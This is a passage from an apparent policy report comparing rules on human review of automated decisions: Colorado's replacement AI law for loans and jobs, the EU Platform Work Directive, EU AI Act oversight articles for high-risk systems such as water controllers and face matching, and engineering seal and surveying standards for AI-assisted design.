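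| Who must prove what | No special rule | Employer must prove compliance once automated use is shown |

The clinician starts with a reason to doubt the software, because the surgeon has examined the patient and explained in writing why she needs the operation. Refusing it means rejecting another professional's opinion. Nobody is required to argue the welder's case before he is dismissed, and his reviewer starts with a decision his employer already favours and a log that appears to support it. Automation bias is a risk in both cases, but the welder's reviewer has less information to counteract it.

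A medical record can also be wrong. If a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis, the software and the clinician may both rely on it, and the clinician's medical licence would not help unless the surgeon's letter contradicted the entry. The protection comes partly from having a second source of evidence, which legislators could also require for employees without licensing the people who review dismissals. The "independent investigation" in the earlier drafts would have done roughly that. SB 947's burden of proof would be worth copying into the rules for insurers, since an insurer, like an employer, is the party that knows how long its reviewer spent on the file.

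## Review on request after an adverse decision

Review on request would let someone like the welder who lost his job over a faulty clock explain the mistake, but only after the decision has taken effect. Colorado has adopted this approach for loans, jobs, housing and several other fields, starting on 1 January 2027. For people who work through apps, the EU combines it with a rule that a human must make the harshest decisions.

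### What waiting for a request saves, and whom it misses

Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 loan applications a month and a careful review takes 45 minutes. Reviewing every refusal before it takes effect would require 1,500 hours of staff time a month. If the lender reviews refusals only on request and 60 applicants ask, it would need 45 hours.

Those reviews may also be better. An employee who checks refusals in advance sees only the file, while an applicant who asks for a review can add something the file lacks, such as proof that she repaid a debt.

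But if 100 of the refusals were mistakes, and only 20 of those applicants are among the 60 who asked, even a perfect reviewer would leave 80 mistakes uncorrected. Some of those 80 applicants will have missed the email, assumed the software was right, or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Green's objection that such rights burden the people already harmed applies here, and it is stronger when nobody outside the lender can see the fault. If the software undervalues everyone who is paid weekly, no single applicant can spot the pattern, and the lender may take the small number of requests as a sign that the software is working well.

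### The law Colorado repealed

Colorado's first AI law, signed in May 2024, was meant to prevent harm. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes a duty of reasonable care for companies that built or used "high-risk" systems, along with risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. The law never took effect. Legislators moved its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and then replaced it after industry criticism and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The replacement, SB 26-189, was introduced on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the law firm Proskauer.

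The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and relies on notices and individual rights. An impact assessment might have found the fault with weekly pay, but now somebody has to work it out from refusal letters.

The law covers more than California's rules do. It applies to businesses of any size and to nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan points out. It also covers insurance and essential government services, which California's rules leave out. However, insurers that already follow Colorado's insurance law on algorithms generally count as compliant.

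### One refused loan

An applicant in Denver asks to borrow $12,000 for a car. The lender's software scores her 41 out of 100 based on her application and credit file, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 50. Her file wrongly lists a default by a stranger with the same name.

Under the statute that replaced the Colorado AI Act, a lender that uses AI software in its lending decisions must tell applicants so beforehand. A prominent public notice or a link in the application process is enough, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The notice must explain how applicants can get more information and a human review if the decision goes against them.

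After the refusal, the lender has 30 days to explain the decision, the software's part in it and her rights. Because federal credit law already requires lenders to send refusal notices, the Colorado Department of Law's draft rules of 11 August, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), let a lender use the federal notice if it also explains how to ask about the software and how to exercise the Colorado rights. She might therefore not receive the description of the software's role that the draft requires where no federal notice applies.

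She can then ask for the personal data behind the decision and correct factual errors, though not opinions, predictions or scores. Under the August draft, if the lender got an entry from someone else and has no document to support it, her statement that the entry is wrong is enough to have it corrected. (The lender might reply that the credit agency's report is such a document.) Once the entry is corrected, she can have the lender run the decision again on the right data and send her the result. That may solve her problem without anyone exercising judgement, because the software could give her 70 points once the stranger's default is removed.

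Human review matters more when the data are right but the conclusion is wrong. An applicant for a car loan may have defaulted on an earlier debt during four months in hospital and since repaid it. She has nothing to correct, so she needs a reviewer who can decide that the default is weak evidence of whether she will repay the car loan.

The answer may come too late to help her if she needs the car to get to work. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that under the rules the attorney general adopted in November, the lender has 10 days to confirm her request and 45 days to finish the review. With the 30 days allowed for the explanation, she could wait 75 days even if she requests the review at once. If she requests her data first, and the lender takes the 45 days that the August draft allowed for that, she could wait 120 days.

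### Five conditions on the reviewer

The act sets five conditions for a "meaningful human review", as Davis Wright Tremaine summarises them. The reviewer must:

- Have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. A call-centre employee who can only repeat the refusal does not qualify.
- Consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. Here that means the hospital letter and the repayment record, and not just the score.
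- Have training in how to do the review.
- Not simply defer to the software's output.
- Have enough information to understand the output, including its intended use, its main limitations, the kinds of data that went in and the principal factors behind it.

The last condition depends partly on the software's developer. The act requires developers to give deployers documents describing the system's limitations and instructions for human review. If those documents lack detail, even a diligent reviewer may not know what 41 points means.

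It is difficult to prove that a reviewer "simply deferred", since an employee who thought hard and agreed with the score produces the same result as one who didn't think at all. The August draft dealt with this by requiring the lender to keep records of the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written justification. The lender's reply to the applicant would also have to give reasons specific to her evidence. The law firm Seyfarth says this would make human review "a staffed, documented process". An investigator would have far more records to examine than under Montana's rule or California's SB 947.

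The draft also required that, where feasible, the reviewer be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. It barred senior managers from steering the result and required the employer to protect the reviewer from retaliation. A two-person lender would struggle to separate the roles, but "where feasible" allows for that. In a large bank the separation seems worth having, because most employees dislike telling their manager that she was wrong to refuse someone.

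Under the adopted rules, which Staney quotes, AI "may not assist" in the review. This ban may not cover every AI tool. The August version barred only automated decision-making technology ("ADMT"), and the act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review. A reviewer could presumably still use software to find the hospital letter in a long file.

### When the lender may decline

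A lender must provide a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, the lender would weigh the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of looking at the evidence, its own size, the extra cost and the availability of qualified reviewers. It would also have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable.

In one of the draft's examples, a landlord refused to renew a tenant's lease. The software had counted rental violations against the tenant but had no record that an investigation had cleared him of some of them. Because the decision denied him housing, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable. The landlord would have to consider the tenant's evidence unless the landlord could show that doing so was impossible or could not change the result.

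In another example, a shopper applied for a store credit card at the till and was refused. The reviewer checked that the software had worked properly, saw that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold and confirmed the refusal. The draft required nothing more, which is hard to reconcile with the act's conditions because the reviewer looked at no underlying evidence.

The Denver applicant's car loan falls between a home and a store card. If the lender copied the store-card review, it would confirm that the software had counted her default correctly but would not consider the hospital letter. She would do better to explain the hospital stay in her request, because the draft treats atypical circumstances as a reason to review the additional evidence. An applicant who only ticks a box marked "human review" might get the more limited review, in which case the right would work best for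 people who can write a good letter of complaint.

The August draft also required the deployer to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". Suspending a loan refusal would do little for the applicant, who would still have no loan. But the same rule could keep a tenant in his home or keep an existing bank account open.

According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted rules still specify when a company can decline a request for review, and they also expressly cover decisions about existing debts. If the applicant gets her loan and software later sends the account to collections, she could have a second chance to request a review.

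### When a score "materially influences" a decision

She has these rights only if the software "materially influenced" the refusal. The rulemaking changed what that phrase means. The department had proposed two standards for when an output is too minor to count as material influence. The consumer lenders' association, AFSA (2026), thought the second better reflected lending, because an output could be minor where independent factors played a "significantly larger role". But it noted that the independent factor in automated lending is often a fixed rule, such as a minimum credit score, rather than a person's analysis.

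The department's interim draft of 6 October adopted the second standard. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the draft also accepted consistently applied cut-offs as evidence that an output did not matter. This could be a serious gap. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone with a default in the past three years. It could argue that this rule, not the 41 points, decided the case. The applicant would then have no right under the act to challenge the stranger's default, even though that entry caused her refusal.

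The interim draft also presumed material influence where the output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and the output was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw objected that this confused correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the software, so a business would have less reason to pay for a trained reviewer.

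The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December. In the passages Staney quotes, the presumption applies if the deployer reviews a score or recommendation about the person before or during the decision, and the outcome is not mentioned. The deployer can now rebut the presumption by showing, among other things, that its decision departed from the output. If that is the whole test, the Chamber succeeded in removing the wording it disliked, but the resulting presumption is broader.

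In the adopted rules' hiring example, a manager who studies work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees their AI scores falls under the presumption, but can probably rebut it with evidence of that work. The presumption can't be rebutted if the manager simply hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else. It helps to show that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information, had enough time to do so, and had the expertise and authority to disagree.

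### The Chamber's case and EPIC's

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) had asked in July for a much larger exclusion. It argued that the act should not cover decisions made by a person who exercises independent judgement, even if that person frequently agrees with the software. The test, in its view, should be whether the person has the "practical ability and authority" to override the software, not how often they do. The Chamber is right that agreement alone proves little, but an unused power to override leaves no trace, and a refused applicant cannot see whether anyone considered using it. A presumption that the lender can rebut puts the burden on the lender, which has the records.

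Crenshaw argued that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override, and that the interim draft was too prescriptive. He omits three of the statute's five conditions for the review, including the duty to consider primary evidence. His argument is stronger against the draft's independence requirements, which are not among the five.

He also wanted lenders to disclose categories of data sources, such as "consumer reporting agencies", instead of naming each source. He warned that tracing every source through a chain of vendors might be impossible, and that disclosing final scores could help people reverse-engineer a lender's model. The warning about scores has some merit, since the Denver applicant needs to see the false default more than her score of 41. But she does need the source's name, because the next lender will also see the default until the source removes it.

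In July, by contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and its co-signers welcomed the department's use of its power to write rules that protect consumers. In October, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay pressed for stronger rules, and a lawyer from EPIC testified at the public hearing on 26 October. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, gave a practical reason for detailed rules in her comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. She wrote that a right to review needs "more than an invitation to appeal", because the person must be able to identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong. Her argument is convincing here, because an applicant who sees a credit entry and its source can contest it in a sentence, but has little idea what to contest if she learns only that the lender considered her "credit history".

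Business groups at the hearing also complained about the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The complaint was fair, because the attorney general adopted the rules only six weeks before they take effect. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months or, failing that, staged deadlines that would put human review first. The department offered a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind anyone later.

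### If the lender ignores the request

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. The applicant cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For now, a court order in xAI's lawsuit prevents enforcement over anything that happens no later than 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

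From 1 January the lender will therefore owe her a review, but she will have little recourse if it never replies. The 60 days would be a reasonable time to correct a missing line in a notice. They help less with a late review, because reconsidering her application after a warning puts the lender's records in order but doesn't make up for the months she spent without a car.

### App workers in the European Union

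The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, whether they are employees or self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. A platform may let software make less serious decisions, such as how to allocate deliveries, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review afterwards.

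Suppose software flags a courier for fraud because her phone lost its signal during three deliveries. The software can recommend suspending her account, but a person has to decide. If that person suspends her, she must receive written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. She can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the competence and authority to do so, and if she requests a review, the platform must answer within two weeks.

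| | Colorado SB 26-189 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved to humans | None | Restriction, suspension, termination and similar harm |
| Explanation | Within 30 days of the decision | Written reasons for the most serious decisions by the day they take effect |
| Answer to a request for review | Within 45 days | Within two weeks |
| Limit on the right | Commercial reasonableness | No such limit |
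| If the decision was wrong | Reviewer can override it | Platform must correct it or pay compensation if it infringed the worker's rights |

The directive also does more for workers who would not request a review themselves. Their representatives can request one for them where national law or practice allows it. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated systems on workers at least every two years. An evaluation could show that the software flags couriers in areas with poor phone coverage, a pattern no courier could detect from a single suspension.

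Colorado's law is more exact than the directive about the review itself. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend a courier, but it does not list the evidence that person must read. A manager could approve a long list of suspensions without opening the delivery records, and a court would then have to decide whether a human had really made those decisions. The directive does require trained staff with the power to override the software, and it protects them from dismissal for using that power.

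Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rights into national law, so the courier's position depends on what her country has enacted. If it has enacted nothing, she generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may have a claim for damages against the state. Article 22 of the GDPR also still applies if no human was meaningfully involved in suspending her. The Dutch regulator fined Uber under data-protection law, not the directive.

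## Oversight built into the system under the EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight concern the AI system rather than the individual decisions it leads to, so they would not help the suspended courier ask a person to reconsider her suspension. Article 14 requires the developer, whom the Act calls the provider, to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee it. Remote biometric identification is the only technology for which the Act requires people to check an output before anyone acts on it.

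Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk under the Act, so the employer with the résumé-ranking tool will have to assign a trained person to oversee it. Article 22 of the GDPR still determines whether anyone has to open the 190 rejected files.

Neither article binds anyone yet. The EU postponed both in July 2026, and they will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

### Five abilities, two sets of duties

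The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act mostly lets the developer and deployer decide how to provide these abilities. The table suggests ways to provide each one for a system that controls the pumps and valves of a city's water network.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What the developer builds | Whom the deployer assigns |
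|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Instructions that admit, say, that its pressure forecasts are poor in hard frost, and a display that flags odd readings | An operator on every shift who knows the network well enough to recognise an odd reading |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Confidence levels and warnings beside each recommendation | Operators with training on the risk, and enough of them that each has time to question an output |
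| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A view of which sensors led the system to propose closing a valve | Someone who can read that view and compare it with the raw data |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Manual control of each valve, and a way to undo the last command | An operator with authority to use those controls without first ringing a manager |
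| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop control that returns the network to fixed pressure settings | Someone on duty who can then run the network by hand |

The second ability is weaker than it may look. The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but someone who is aware of it can still fail to resist it. An operator who has watched a training video on the subject may still accept every proposal when tired.

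The last ability requires more engineering than adding a stop button. If the operator cuts power to the controller, a pump may keep running against a closed valve and burst a main. The developer therefore has to work out in advance what counts as a safe state for this network. Reversal also has limits, since reopening a valve does not recover contaminated water that has already reached people's homes.

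The developer can still require prior review through the instructions for use. Article 14 lets the developer build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must follow the instructions. If the instructions require an operator to approve any closure that would cut off more than 500 homes, the utility must arrange this. The developer therefore has much influence over whether anyone reviews individual outputs. Strict instructions protect the developer from blame after an accident, but they also make the product more expensive to run and harder to sell.

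*Article 26*, published online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, says that the deployer's overseers need competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". Montana's definition of a reviewer includes training and authority but not support, which could matter a great deal in practice. The control-room operator with 96 seconds for each of 300 proposals may be competent and fully authorised, but it would be hard to say that her employer supports her.

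The deployer must also monitor the system, and must suspend it and alert the developer and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer must tell workers before using such a system on them. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them. If the system proposes closing a valve at 3:12 and someone accepts at 3:13, the logs will record both events but not whether that person looked at the pressure readings.

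### Two people before anyone acts on a face match

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

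Suppose a port's cameras match a man near the gate to a list of people banned from the site. Two guards must each compare the images and confirm the match before anyone turns him away or even goes over to question him, because the Act's phrase "no action" is broad enough to cover both. If only one guard confirms the match, the port may not act on it. The rule doesn't apply to a gate camera that only checks whether a welder is the person named on his pass, because the Act treats that as verification rather than identification.

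The word "separately" matters because it affects how many false matches the second guard catches. If each guard wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred. If the second guard sees her colleague's answer and goes along with it, the rate returns to nearly one in ten. The real rate probably lies between the two, since a man who closely resembles the person on the list could fool two careful guards working apart. Under Recital 73 of the Act, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks.

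The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate. A police force cannot decide this for itself. Even where the exception applies, Article 26(10) forbids police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on a match from recorded footage. The word "solely" again leaves open how much a person has to contribute.

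### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent conformity assessment under EU product law. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas according to the law firm Cuatrecasas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Some systems in these areas are exempt because they pose no significant risk, for example those that perform only a narrow procedural task.

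Cuatrecasas also reports the Commission's view that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A deployer therefore can't avoid the high-risk duties by adding someone to click "approve", as it might under a rule that covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means.

Annex III's critical infrastructure category covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, says the Commission's draft guidelines also require the deployer to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same water controller could therefore be high-risk in a capital city but fall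 outside this category in a small town whose utility is not designated.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft. An AI pressure sensor in a water network and a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges are both high-risk. A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not high-risk as long as independent safety systems keep working without it.

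The electricity examples are harder to reconcile. The Commission treats AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns. But it excludes such AI when it flags anomalies for a human operator to check, reasoning that it only enriches decision-making. An operator deciding on a shutdown is surely also checking an anomaly, and the second example comes close to letting human involvement change the classification after all. The Commission ought to choose between the two approaches in the final guidelines.

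### A water controller and a construction scheduler

A large city utility designated as a critical entity might use one AI system to run its pumps and valves, while its contractor uses another to schedule the laying of a new main.

The controller closes valves when it detects a burst, which is a safety function. It also times the pumps to save electricity, and a supplier might sell it purely as an efficiency tool. A further difficulty is that ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as things the infrastructure can function without. Read literally, that description could exclude the system that runs the network.

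The 2026 amendments probably settle whether a water-pressure controller is a safety component. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, says that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation or convenience is not a safety component. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component "notwithstanding" that exclusion. A faulty controller could let pressure drop until dirty groundwater seeps into the pipes, so it should qualify however it is marketed. The Commission's draft guidelines date from May, two months before this wording became law.

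Articles 14 and 26 would then require the controls and staff listed in the table. They would not by themselves require an operator to approve each valve movement, whereas the first draft of California's SB 1011 would have.

The scheduler is probably not high-risk. It helps to build a water main rather than operate one, and a bad sequence of trenches mostly costs money. There are two complications:

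- The schedule may fix when the utility shuts the live main to connect the new one. If the control room decides that for itself, the tool only advises. If its output closes the valve automatically, the utility has made it part of the network's operation, and the argument for treating it as a safety component becomes much stronger.
- Annex III's employment entry, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Sending whichever crew is free shouldn't count. Giving the best shifts to workers whom the software rates as fast would, and a software update could add that feature without the contractor thinking of it as a legal change.

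If neither applies, the Act's oversight articles do not require anyone to monitor the scheduler. A public owner that wants human monitoring must require it in the contract, and the EU's model procurement clauses include wording for this.

### The new dates

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later. The regulation is separate from the proposed changes to GDPR Article 22.

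The regulation removed machinery from the part of the Act that applies directly, so a self-driving excavator on the water project would fall mainly under the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add requirements to that law that reflect the Act's, including those on oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A developer that sells or puts into service even one unit of a water controller before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 14, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Deployers of that model are also exempt from Article 26. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city-owned water company would therefore have to establish whether it counts as a public authority, since this could decide whether its existing controller ever has to comply.

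This gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline. It also makes 2028, the date the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives for the Act to take full effect, a little optimistic.

### A draft standard and unfinished guidance

A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications. Developers do not have to follow it, but once the EU lists it in its Official Journal, a system that complies is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

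The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN). Its three categories of oversight measure are retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None involves approving every output in advance, which fits Article 14. For biometric identification, however, the draft has clauses on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent.

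The draft also covers matters the Act leaves vague. Developers would have to consider how fast a person must react, what to do when no person could react in time, and how to deal with overload. The draft also includes testing for automation bias, which is more useful than making operators aware of the bias because a test can show whether they accept planted mistakes.

Only EN 18286, the standard on quality management, has been harmonised. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert), and *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, calls it the first of its kind for the Act. The standard helps a developer organise its work but doesn't specify how an override should function.

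The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a faster procedure for late AI standards. They can skip the formal vote if the consultation result is positive, and leave comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If they use this procedure here, a utility that found a flaw in the override clause might see the clause published before the flaw is fixed. On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency in how these bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

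Guidance is no further along. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk but not how to oversee them. They will not be binding even when final, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of the year as the target for adopting them. The July regulation also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, but sets no date for these. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guide to Article 14, based on the 2024 text.

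### Was the delay justified?

According to the regulation's recitals, late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities together made compliance more expensive than legislators expected. This argument is reasonable for Article 14. A developer that designed its stop control in early 2026 might have had to rebuild it once the standard appeared, and some countries might have had no authority ready to answer the developer's questions.

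On the other side, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. Delay disadvantages people who never chose the system. For example, a job applicant ranked by software in early 2027 cannot rely on the Act's requirement for a competent overseer, and the exemption for older systems could extend that gap for years.

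The argument for waiting is much weaker for Article 26. An employer doesn't need a European standard to choose a competent person, train them and give them the power to switch the tool off. The EU could have kept the original date for those staffing duties and postponed only the design requirements. Overseers would have had poorer controls at first, since better ones weren't yet required, but they could still have rejected a bad recommendation.

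## Public construction and infrastructure projects

Even after December 2027, the EU AI Act's oversight articles will probably not cover the software that schedules work on a new water main. On an American public project, a duty to review that software's recommendations could come from three places:

- Licensing law, which controls what engineers, architects and land surveyors may put their seal on.
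- The public owner's own rules for its staff, bidders and consultants.
- A general AI statute that reaches the owner because it is a government body, as Montana's does.

Of the bridge contractor's three recommendations, only the design change clearly needs human review under any of these statutes, public-project rules or contract terms. The new work sequence and the payment cut usually do not.

### What an engineer's seal certifies

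An engineer seals a drawing by stamping it or adding a digital mark. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are 69 American licensing boards, publishes a model law that states can copy. Its licensure committee proposed a clearer definition of the seal in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). Under the proposal, a seal represents that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". It certifies the engineer's role in the work but does not guarantee that the design has no mistakes.

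Engineers usually call this role responsible charge. According to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, the model law defines it as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. The engineer takes part from conception to completion, and either makes the engineering decisions or directs and supervises the people who make them. An engineer who first sees the drawings when they are finished has not been in responsible charge, however carefully she reads them.

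The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) applies this to work done with AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. Suppose the bridge contractor's tool proposes a lighter steel connection between two girders. In North Carolina, the engineer would go through these steps:

1. She establishes the needs and limits of the project, and uses only data that a licensed professional has verified as accurate and complete.
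2. She examines the design as it develops, with authority to change, reject or approve it.
3. She makes sure that she understands the result and could reproduce it without the AI program.
4. She keeps the inputs, outputs and calculations, which she may need later to prove that she was in charge.
5. She seals the drawing if she is satisfied with it.

The third step is the most demanding, and taken literally it is too strict. If the tool compared 50,000 possible connections, an engineer could not repeat that search by hand, but she could still calculate whether the chosen connection will carry the load. The board would do better to require that calculation instead.

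Where the law requires an engineer's seal, as it ordinarily does for a public bridge, nobody can lawfully build from an AI-generated design that an engineer has not reviewed. The software has no licence and so cannot seal the design, and rule 56.0701(d) of North Carolina's administrative code forbids an engineer to seal a document unless she was in responsible charge of the work.

According to Eben's *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*, that rule binds every licensed engineer, land surveyor and firm in the state. Until May 2024 a licensee could exercise responsible charge only over employees. The change is useful on a large bridge, where several firms often share the design.

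Utah's statute is more explicit about timing. One of its sealing provisions, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the engineer to review the work for compliance with the law and professional standards. The engineer must make any necessary corrections before submitting the final plan to a building official, or to a client who would take it as complete.

### A thorough check and a cursory one

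In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), NSPE's ethics board considered a case about how much checking is enough. An environmental engineer used AI to draft both a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changing groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features that local regulations required.

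The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge over the plans. It accepted that the report was under the engineer's direction and control, but criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out technical citations.

The finding on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition, since the software wrote the draft and the engineer reviewed it afterwards. One explanation is that the engineer was involved before the draft existed, having gathered the information, written the prompts and observed the site for over a year. But the engineer supplied the information for the plans too, so the depth of the check seems to have mattered more than its timing.

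For design work, the board compared the software to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the constraints first, then question the software's proposals and understand the result before accepting it. AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's.

The board also found that engineers have no professional duty to tell a client that they use AI unless the contract requires it, so an agency that wants to know has to ask. The board nevertheless favoured disclosure where AI plays a substantial role.

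### Which professional rules bind

State boards can discipline engineers, while NSPE and the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) are voluntary societies that cannot take away a licence. The societies' statements may still influence a board or a court, but an engineer does not break the law merely by ignoring them.

Some boards think their existing rules are enough to cover AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as another software tool. Licensees should not rely on it without oversight and review, and should check that the outputs they seal are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted principles. Unlike North Carolina's guidelines, the opinion does not require the engineer to be able to reproduce the result.

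In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its licensees a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), enclosing a national position statement that NCEES adopted in 2025. Under this statement, Position Statement 6.10, licensed professionals must independently check AI outputs "before implementation". The requirement applies to the kind of work discussed in Stites & Harbison's alert about human review on construction projects, and its wording is close to the alert's. The board told licensees that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule, so it is only advisory there. NCEES also urges state boards to write their own rules.

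The law firm Baker Donelson's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence in Construction* dates NSPE's policy on AI to February 2025 and interprets it as holding engineers who use AI to ordinary licensure standards. In the policy, NSPE argues that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure. This could include an engineer who runs such a system, but if a legislature took up the idea, it would matter more to the developer of the bridge tool, because the developer's programmers may have no engineering licence.

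In *Policy Statement 573* (2024), ASCE states that civil engineers must keep responsibility for planning, designing, building, operating and maintaining projects, and that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. Because it includes building, the statement covers more than sealed drawings and arguably extends to the order of work. However, it is advisory and does not specify who should check a schedule or when.

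The position is similar in Europe, where engineers in many countries have authority to certify or approve work. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) describes that responsibility as personal and says engineers cannot delegate it to a tool.

### Chartered surveyors and the value of work

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) can set binding rules for its members. According to RICS (2026), its AI standard, in force since March, is its first global standard on AI, though local law takes precedence. The standard could matter for the payment cut, because chartered surveyors often value construction work.

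*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) applies its requirements to AI output that has a "material impact" on the surveying service. Its examples include a summary that the surveyor relies on when writing a report and a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate. The payment tool's figure would meet that test if a surveyor based a valuation on it, even if she made the final decision.

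The surveyor must then record in writing whether the output is reliable enough to use. The record covers her assumptions, each concern with its reason, and anything that could reduce the concern. A qualified, named surveyor must prepare the record or supervise its preparation, and accept responsibility for using the output. The standard sets no deadline, but it makes sense to decide whether the output is reliable before using it.

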